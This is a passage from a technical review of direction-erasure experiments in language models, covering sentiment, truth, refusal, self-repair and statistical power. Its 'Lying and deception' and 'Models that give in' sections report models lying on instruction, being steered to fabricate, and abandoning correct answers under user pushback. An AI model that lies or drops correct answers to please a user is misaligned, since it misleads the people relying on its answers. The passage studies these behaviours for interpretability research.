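Erasing a direction at every position can show that a model relies on it, but not where in the text the model stores the information. Tigges and colleagues therefore repeated the erasure only at the commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, or 36 percent of the above-chance accuracy, and the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 18 percent.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, and this erasure did not edit the activations at the emotional words. The loss must therefore come from sentiment that attention had moved to the commas and that later positions read from there. The researchers call this summarization, meaning that the model collects a phrase's sentiment at a neutral token and later uses that instead of reading each emotional word again.

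They also replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points and the gap by 17 percent, almost the same as before. For this task, nearly everything useful at the commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction. The earlier comma result is also unlikely to come from setting the sentiment coordinate to an unusual value, because the average comma activation has a typical value and had almost the same effect.

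The paper says that the commas account for nearly half of the full effect, which is right for accuracy (18 of 38 points). But they account for only about a quarter of the reduction in the gap (18 of 71 percentage points). The two measures differ because an answer changes only when the gap crosses zero, so answers for reviews with a small gap change first and the others need a much stronger edit. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the sentiment the model stores at the commas.

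A second experiment supports the claim about location. The researchers gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them and both receive an invitation, and compared the scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word after "John feels very". They patched in values from stories with the preferences reversed, while keeping the attention patterns fixed so that later positions drew on the commas as much as before.

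| What they patched | Change in the gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases without their commas | −38% |
| Commas alone | −37% |

The last two rows add up to the first, so the words and the commas each supplied about half of the effect. When the researchers used full stops instead, patching them had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. This ratio rose to 1.15 when they inserted irrelevant text after each phrase, with 22 extra tokens. In these experiments, the researchers patched everything that attention read from a position, not only the sentiment coordinate. The results therefore show where the model kept the preference, but not that it used a single direction to do so.

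### Sentiment outside the shared direction

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, studied what remains after removing a shared sentiment direction. They used 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version of each event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The resulting 3,536 texts formed pairs with the same event, tone and audience but opposite sentiment.

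The researchers calculated a shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for its positive partner, then averaged the differences. On new events, the average difference had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with this shared direction. But in individual pairs, the direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference.

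Both figures can be true because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one pair. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2, at right angles to it. The shared part makes up 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the squared length. If we average over 33 events, the number in the test set, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, and the squared length of their average is about 4/33, or 0.12, instead of 4. The cosine between the overall average and the shared direction is then 1/√1.12, or about 0.94.

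After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a pair's tone or audience from the remainder more often than they could with shuffled labels. The difference between positive and negative texts is therefore slightly different in formal writing than in casual writing.

The researchers computed the shared direction as the average of all the differences, so the remainders average to exactly zero over the training texts. If the formal pairs have an extra component in one direction, the other pairs must balance it with an opposite one. A later layer could therefore use the remainder to recover sentiment only if it also used information about the tone or audience. Some sentiment could survive the erasure of a single direction in this way, but that doesn't show that it did in Pythia.

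Du and colleagues also erased the directions that carried tone or audience in the remainder. Measures of that information fell to between 46 and 64 percent of their original level, while erasing random directions left them almost unchanged. They made this edit on stored differences rather than while the model was running. The experiment therefore shows which directions contain the information, as a probe would, but not whether the model relies on them.

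They tested behaviour with activation addition in Llama, adding a direction for the target tone after removing its overlap with the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o compared each result with a control and judged the result closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons. The requested positive or negative outcome stayed the same in 150 of 152 outputs. This is good evidence that Llama can change tone without changing sentiment. But the researchers computed each tone direction by averaging over positive and negative texts, so it doesn't represent the tone-specific part of sentiment that they had found in the remainder. Whether a model uses that part to judge or express sentiment remains untested.

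### Truth cones

The most direct erasures of truth directions in chat models come from Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*. They gave Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it wasn't. They blocked every other output. Before the erasure, the models almost always answered correctly.

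The researchers adapted the concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues developed for refusal, in which every mixture of several perpendicular directions should have the desired effect. Training rewarded a direction if erasing it on true statements led to "No", adding it on false statements led to "Yes", and erasing it on everyday instructions left the output nearly unchanged. The table shows the percentage of true statements that the model first answered correctly but answered "No" after the erasure. For cones with several dimensions, the figures are averages over random mixtures of the directions.

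| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

A single direction was enough to switch nearly every answer in all five models, so the figures don't support Yu and colleagues' claim that more dimensions generally improve the result. The three larger models also have five-dimensional cones that work almost as well. As with refusal, such a cone doesn't prove that the model has five separate representations of truth.

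The researchers also compared the directions in each cone with a difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the first direction had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference-in-means direction, and the others had cosines smaller than a hundred-millionth. From this, they conclude that difference-in-means captures only one facet of truth. But even random directions in a model of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from the procedure that keeps the directions perpendicular, not from anything the model learned.

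To check for side effects, the researchers compared the original and edited models' word predictions on 200 everyday instructions. The average difference was small (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.026 to 0.045, where 0 means identical predictions). Training had rewarded small differences, and the researchers discarded cones with a direction above 0.1, but the check still makes general damage unlikely. They report no random-direction control and no separate success rate for adding the directions.

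Yu and colleagues used the same method to train a cone for sentiment on the Treebank, but found nothing meaningful. This doesn't count against a single sentiment direction, since a cone requires several directions that work together. They also couldn't find a usable direction for toxicity. Erasing one candidate made the output unintelligible. Erasing the difference-in-means direction stopped outright refusals, but the model still avoided writing toxic text.

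### Does a switch from "Yes" to "No" mean that truth is gone?

After the erasure, the models answered "No" to almost every true statement. If the erasure had only made the two answers equally likely, we would expect about half of each, so the models must have leaned towards "No". This lean could come from a loss of truth information, a push towards "false" or a preference for one answer word.

The share of true statements whose answers switch after an erasure depends on the model's constant preference for "Yes" or "No", even when the erasure removes the same information. Using the formula from the sentiment example, suppose a model answers "Yes" when t + b is above zero, where t is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and b is the constant preference. The model answers correctly before the erasure whether b is −0.5 or 0.5. Erasing t leaves only b, so a model with b at −0.5 then says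 "No" to everything and all the true statements switch, while a model with b at 0.5 says "Yes" to everything and none of them do.

Training for "No" favours directions that produce the first outcome. It can also change a direction so that erasing it lowers b, by removing a constant contribution to "Yes" that is unrelated to the statement.

To help distinguish the explanations, the researcher could also erase the same direction on false statements, and could reverse the question so that "Yes" means the statement is false. The table shows the answers each explanation predicts.

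| Effect of the erasure | True statement, "Is it true?" | False statement, "Is it true?" | True statement, "Is it false?" | False statement, "Is it false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Truth information is gone and the model prefers "No" | No | No | No | No |
| Every statement looks false | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| True and false are reversed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Yu and colleagues' switching rate covers only the first column of answers, where the last three rows are identical. A strong enough preference for "No" could even produce the second row with the truth information still in the activations.

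Some evidence suggests that the effect isn't limited to the English word "No". Using "true" and "false" as the answers made no significant difference, and when the output was unrestricted, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". But "No", "Nein" and "false" are all negative verdicts, so the models may still have had a general preference for denying things. Asking the reversed question would test for this, much as Zhao and colleagues used a reversed question to separate harmfulness from refusal.

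Another experiment shows that erasing a direction can remove true answers even when that direction doesn't represent truth. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports results on 116 prompts that Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, answered correctly. Erasing the direction for the correct answer word removed the true answer in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction. The model still built the right sentence but got the name wrong. The paper presents this only as a check that the erasure works, since a word should disappear when a researcher erases its direction. But if a study reported only the fall in correct answers, the result would look the same as erasing a truth direction.

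### Negated statements

Even a direction that does represent truth may work only for some kinds of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth needs at least two dimensions once a dataset includes negation. Building on their work, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computed a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B from affirmative statements and used it to rank pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement ranked higher in 98.1 percent of affirmative pairs but only 7.9 percent of negated pairs, so the direction almost completely reversed under negation.

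The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. Erasing the affirmative direction removes the whole average difference between true and false affirmative statements, but only 17 percent (the cosine squared) of the squared length of the corresponding difference for negated statements. A model could therefore fail completely on "The Sun is a star" and still handle "The Sun is not a planet". An erasure tested only on affirmative statements can't show that the model has lost the distinction between true and false in general.

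A direction that combined both kinds of statement did better, ranking 95.4 percent of the negated pairs correctly. But a single direction also worked less well when the facts were more varied. On well-known facts, it ranked 93.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 98.9 percent for a probe that could use the whole activation. On a mixture of two public datasets, many of whose facts the model probably didn't know, the direction ranked 63.8 percent correctly and the probe 84.1 percent.

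Vicidomini also found that a truth direction can partly represent the answer word. The statements in each pair differed only in one word near the end, such as "star" and "planet". When Vicidomini took the activation at that word instead of at the full stop after it, a single direction did almost as well as the full probe in every model. The direction was picking up the difference between the two words, so this result is not strong evidence for a one-dimensional truth feature. All of these results concern how well truth can be read from activations, so they don't show which directions the model uses to answer.

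### Lying and deception

A model can represent a statement as false and still assert it, for instance because a user told it to lie. Erasing what makes a model lie may be more like erasing refusal than erasing truth. Models answer most questions honestly by default, so the erasure should restore the honest answer rather than make the model indifferent to whether its answer is true.

Most experiments on truth and sentiment directions have added or subtracted the directions, not erased them. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found a direction that tracked lying and shifted activations away from it while the model followed an instruction to lie. The share of honest answers rose from 20 to 60 percent, and shifting activations toward the direction lowered it to zero. The study also looked for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most, and found that setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero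 reduced its lies to about the rate of its ordinary factual errors. That is evidence that the model relied on those heads to lie, but a head carries many features, and these heads had been selected for their effect.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) added four deception directions in turn and had a judge score how much the model fabricated. The score rose from 6.2 to as much as 84.8 with the best direction and to between 45.6 and 47.8 with the other three. Six random directions left it between 3.4 and 7.4. At the highest score, the judge rated the text's coherence at 97 out of 100, so incoherent text doesn't explain the rise.

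Two other studies reported null results. *Rift* (2026) computed a direction that separated lies from honest answers well in several models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction never made the model give a plausible false answer (0 of 8 trials), and subtracting it never restored the truth when the model was lying (0 of 8). The study concludes that these models' deception can be read from the direction but not induced through it. Eight trials are too few to support this conclusion, since an intervention that worked 30 percent of the time would still fail all eight about 6 percent of the time. Adding the direction at moderate strength also often made the model say it wasn't sure, so the direction did affect its answers.

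*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading a feature and changing behaviour through it. A linear probe could identify the truth perfectly from the activations of a model that answered every question from a "rival" falsely. Small shifts along the probe's direction had no consistent effect in 1,000 trials per condition. The shifts may have been too weak, since the largest was under 9 percent of the typical length of an activation. The model also gave no true answers before the shifts, so the experiment could detect only an increase.

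None of these results shows whether a chat model relies on a single direction to lie, because adding or subtracting a direction can't show whether the model needs it. A direct test would be to erase the direction in a model that has been told to lie, and count true answers separately from refusals, expressions of doubt and new errors. If the model went back to giving true answers, the erasure would have removed something it needs to lie. If it became unsure or made different mistakes, the direction would more likely carry information about the answer itself.

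## If the behaviour survives erasure, is the feature unused?

A behaviour can continue after a researcher erases a direction because the model doesn't use the feature. BERT's final prediction step, for instance, seems not to use phrase boundaries. But at least four other explanations fit the same null result, and each needs a different check.

| Why the behaviour might survive | What to check |
|---|---|
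| The model doesn't use the feature | Whether the other four explanations fail |
| The researcher erased the wrong direction | Whether other directions, found by other methods or from other examples, have an effect |
| Information about the feature remains elsewhere | Whether new probes can read the feature from the edited activations |
| Later layers compensate | Whether the behaviour stops when those layers can't react to the erasure |
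| The study is too small | Whether the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter |

The same explanations apply to partial results. If erasing a feature stops a quarter of a behaviour, the other three quarters still need to be explained.

### What the erasure removes

Write d for the difference-in-means vector and |d| for its length, so that r̂ = d/|d|. Erasing r̂ changes d, the gap between the two class averages, in the same way as it changes a single activation:

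d − r̂(r̂ᵀd) = d − r̂|d| = 0

The two classes now have the same average activation at the layer and token position where the researcher computed the direction. A later component that reads this activation with a weighted sum therefore gets the same average value from both classes. The match is exact only for the examples used to compute the averages, and a small difference usually remains on new inputs.

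*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the stronger result that no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess if and only if the class averages are equal. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. Convexity means that the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear classifier therefore can't do better than it would if we replaced every activation with the average of its class. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input for both classes and could only make a constant guess.

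So if erasing the difference-in-means direction has no effect, a more elaborate linear eraser is unlikely to help at the same site. LEACE, the eraser that Belrose and colleagues propose, isn't more thorough in this sense, but it changes the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection does too when activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so plain projection usually changes them more than it needs to.

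The guarantee doesn't extend to other sites. Suppose that at another layer, the difference between the class averages has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with r̂. Erasing r̂ there removes a part of length 0.6. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remaining part has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and a linear reader can still use it. With a cosine of 0.9, 44 percent of the length would remain, and with a cosine of 0.99, 14 percent would. Later layers can make up for a shorter difference by giving it more weight, unless other variation along the same direction obscures it.

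Computing a separate direction for every layer of the unedited model doesn't fully solve this, because each erasure changes the activations that reach the next layer. Belrose and colleagues instead compute the first layer's eraser, apply it, and use the edited activations to compute the next layer's eraser. They call the procedure concept scrubbing.

Removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.90, so the erasure removed almost half of the model's advantage over that baseline.

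In BERT, by contrast, erasing part of speech from a single layer had only a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8. A researcher who tested only one early layer could have concluded that BERT hardly needs parts of speech. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from erasing at every layer. But Elazar and colleagues had found that BERT largely recovers part of speech after an early erasure, which would explain the weak effect in early layers.

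### What a linear reader can't see

The two classes can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose the erasure leaves a coordinate that is always 0 for class A, and for class B is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both classes average 0, but a rule that assigns anything below −0.5 to class B gets every A and two thirds of the Bs right, which is 83 percent accuracy on a balanced set.

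The theorem allows this because it is about average convex loss, and the loss for a cut-off isn't convex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, A scores higher than B in two thirds of pairs, even though their averages are equal.

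A transformer can use such differences because its MLPs are nonlinear. A unit that outputs −x when x is negative, and 0 otherwise, gives 0 for class A and an average of 2/3 for class B. When the MLP adds this output to the residual stream, the class averages differ again, and any later linear component can read the feature. An erasure at the next step removes the output if it lies along r̂, but otherwise the output stays.

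Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all nonlinear information about a feature from an activation without destroying much else, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. Erasers designed against one kind of nonlinear probe have worked poorly against others. A network could even encode a feature much as encryption hides a message. Nobody suggests that language models do this with sentiment or refusal, but because it is possible, a probe's failure to find a feature doesn't prove that the information is gone.

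Erasure can also make the average representations of men and women equal overall while leaving differences within a subgroup, such as between male and female nurses. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, after which a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. They then measured how much more often a profession classifier recognised the profession of one gender than of the other. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so some of the bias survived. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

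### Layers that compensate

Even a complete erasure at one site can have little effect if the rest of the network adjusts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed facts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect by sending its output straight to the model's final step and recording how much it raised the score of the top answer. They measured the layer's total effect by replacing its output with its output on other prompts and letting the later layers respond.

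For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although we would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. After the researchers replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than usual, and some MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less.

Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the right answer's score. Removing it raises a later layer's contribution from 1 to 2 and an MLP's from −1.5 to −1. The score therefore falls by only 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, half of the removed layer's direct contribution.

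This model developed backups even though its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that can encourage backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. The backups must therefore have another cause.

Part of the apparent repair may need no backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes some of it to the rescaling step before the output, which brings activations to a similar length. If an erasure removes 36 percent of an activation's squared length, 80 percent of its length remains, so the rescaling multiplies what is left by 1.25. Suppose the right answer led by 6 points, 2 of them from the erased direction. The lead would fall to 4 without rescaling, but only to 5 with it. The paper also finds self-repair as a whole too noisy to summarise in one number.

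This rescaling can hide damage from a measure such as log-odds, but it can't keep a model from changing its answer, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The boost is also small for most erasures. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the refusal direction removed about 10 percent of the squared length on harmful requests, so the boost would be about 5 percent.

Layers also counteract each other in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. If both contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's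 contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

Erasure at a single layer is harder to interpret when the next layer cancels part of what was added. Suppose a layer adds 5 along a direction and the next layer normally subtracts 1. Erasing the 5 before the next layer runs also prevents that subtraction, so later layers lose 4 instead of 5. For some directions, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancelled the whole contribution. A probe could read a feature along such a direction at one layer and find nothing at the next. Erasing the feature would matter only if the next layer used it before cancelling it, so unchanged behaviour could well mean that the model barely uses the feature.

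Erasing a direction at every layer stops later layers from restoring it, but they can still compensate along other directions. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the features that could sustain refusal were inactive when the intact models processed harmful prompts, and became active only after the researchers suppressed other features. The models often kept refusing unless these newly active features were suppressed too.

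A backup like this is harder to find than the one in the toy circuit, which is active all along. A researcher who lists every feature active during a normal refusal will miss the dormant one. Dormant features also make it harder to judge whether a feature is unused. In the intact model, the suppressed features may produce the refusal without any contribution from the dormant ones. The refusal survives the erasure because the edited model produces it in another way, so its survival is weak evidence about how the intact model produces it.

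To test for compensation, a researcher can record the suspected backup's outputs in a normal run and hold them at those values during the erasure. If the behaviour now stops, the backup had been compensating for the erased feature. Holding all the later layers fixed would be a mistake, because the feature may normally affect the behaviour through them. Fixing them would block that effect, so the behaviour would survive the erasure even though the model normally uses the feature.

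### Models that give in

A null result may also be too imprecise to show anything. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil studied chat models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They asked trivia questions, replied to correct answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

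To find a direction for giving in, they averaged the differences between the model's activations when it gave in and when it held firm on the same question. They then measured how well the direction distinguished the two outcomes on questions they had not used to find it. Before collecting any data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. The table shows changes in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals.

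| Model | AUROC | Questions | Gave in normally (%) | Change after erasure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only erasing the direction with the highest AUROC clearly changed behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than whether it passes a significance test, predicts whether erasing its direction will change behaviour. The 1.5B model's direction had passed a significance test, but in their view erasing it had no effect.

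The interval for the 1.5B model doesn't support this, because it includes both zero and −4.8, the effect in the 7B model. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8 points. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.7, so the difference could easily be chance. If the true effect in the 1.5B model had been 4.8 points, a study of this size would have found it significant only about 65 percent of the time. Raising that to the usual 80 percent would take about 140 questions, and detecting an effect half as large equally often would take about 550.

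Because the smaller model gives in more often, we could instead compare the proportion of reversals that the erasure stopped in each model. It stopped 27 percent of the 7B model's reversals. The same proportion of the smaller model's normal 24.0 percent reversal rate would be a drop of 6.5 points, just outside that model's interval. But the 27 percent is uncertain, since the 7B interval runs from 7 to 47 percent of the normal rate.

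Grading errors also make real effects look smaller. A language model graded the answers, and one of the researchers checked 200 of them, all from the 1.5B Qwen model and a 1B Llama. The grader marked 86 percent of the wrong answers as wrong, but it also marked 15 percent of the right ones as wrong. If these rates are the same before and after erasure, the measured change is about 71 percent of the true one. A true fall of 3 points would appear as 2.1, the figure in the table.

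The Llama result is much stronger evidence that the erasure has little or no effect. Its interval rules out a fall of more than 2 points. It also differs from the Qwen 7B result by 6.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so erasing this direction almost certainly has less effect in Llama than erasing its counterpart has in Qwen 7B. About 13 percent of Llama's replies in this experiment got stuck in repetition, but this happened equally often with and without the erasure, and leaving out the replies that gave no answer hardly changed the result.

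Llama may still use some other direction when it gives in. Each comparison used the same question but two different kinds of pushback, such as an appeal to experts and an expression of disappointment, so the direction may partly reflect the wording of the objection. When Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each kind of pushback, Llama's directions had cosine similarities of only 0.35 to 0.49 with one another. But Qwen 7B's directions were no more alike, and erasure worked in that model, so the low similarity can't easily explain the difference between the two models.

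Three models are also too few to show that probe quality predicts the effect. If the two were unrelated, the best probe would still have the largest effect one time in three. The pattern is also less consistent than the paper suggests, because the worst of the three directions reduced reversals more than the middle one did. The models also differ in size and family, which could matter more than their probes. The 14B Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that erasure to save money. A better test would erase many directions of varying quality within one model.

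The positive result also lacks a control for general damage within the 7B model. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the erasure in the 1.5B model as that control, but the 1.5B model is a different network. Erasing random directions in the 7B model would have shown whether that model gives in less often after any disturbance.

### Detection without control

Probe quality may not predict causal effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) describe a perfect probe whose direction apparently doesn't have a large effect. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, as in "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

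The researchers built one detection direction from words that open cautious or confident replies, and another from the average difference between activations on invented and real names. They compared both with a direction for declining to answer, also built from opening words. The cosines were 0.12 and −0.06, compared with about 0.02 for typical unrelated directions in this model. Removing the detection component at the end of the network hardly changed the model's next-word prediction, and its reply still began with "Nor", the first part of "Norlandia".

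Behaviour that survives erasure is weak evidence that the model ignores what it detects, because earlier layers may already have used the information, as with BERT's phrase boundaries. The first word is also a poor measure here, because "Norlandia is a small country" and "Norlandia doesn't exist" start with the same word.

Adding the detection direction built from opening words gave partial control and lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent, without making the model refuse any real questions. Adding the direction built from activations made the model refuse less. Both directions separated real from invented names almost perfectly, but their cosine was only 0.11. Many different directions can separate the names that well when there are only 100 questions and 2,304 dimensions.

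Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict which features a researcher can steer. Their contrasting case was whether the model wraps computer-readable output in formatting marks. One direction, built from the first symbols of the two formats, both distinguished the formats and switched the model from one to the other every time. But a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to it, just as with the invented names. The cosine was close to chance whether or not the behaviour was easy to control.

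The researchers also compared Gemma with Llama 3.2 1B, which has a similarly low cosine of 0.20 but refused all the questions about invented things. They call this a double dissociation because they say Gemma detects invented things but does little in response, while Llama's refusals don't come from detection. But a double dissociation needs two lesions, and they compared two intact models. Llama answered questions about real things, so it must have used some information about which names were real, even if that information didn't lie along the measured direction.

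The same is true of Gemma, to a lesser degree. On a harder set of questions, with no intervention, it refused 12 of the 30 questions about obviously invented names and none of the 55 about real things. It couldn't have done this without using some of the information that the probe detects.
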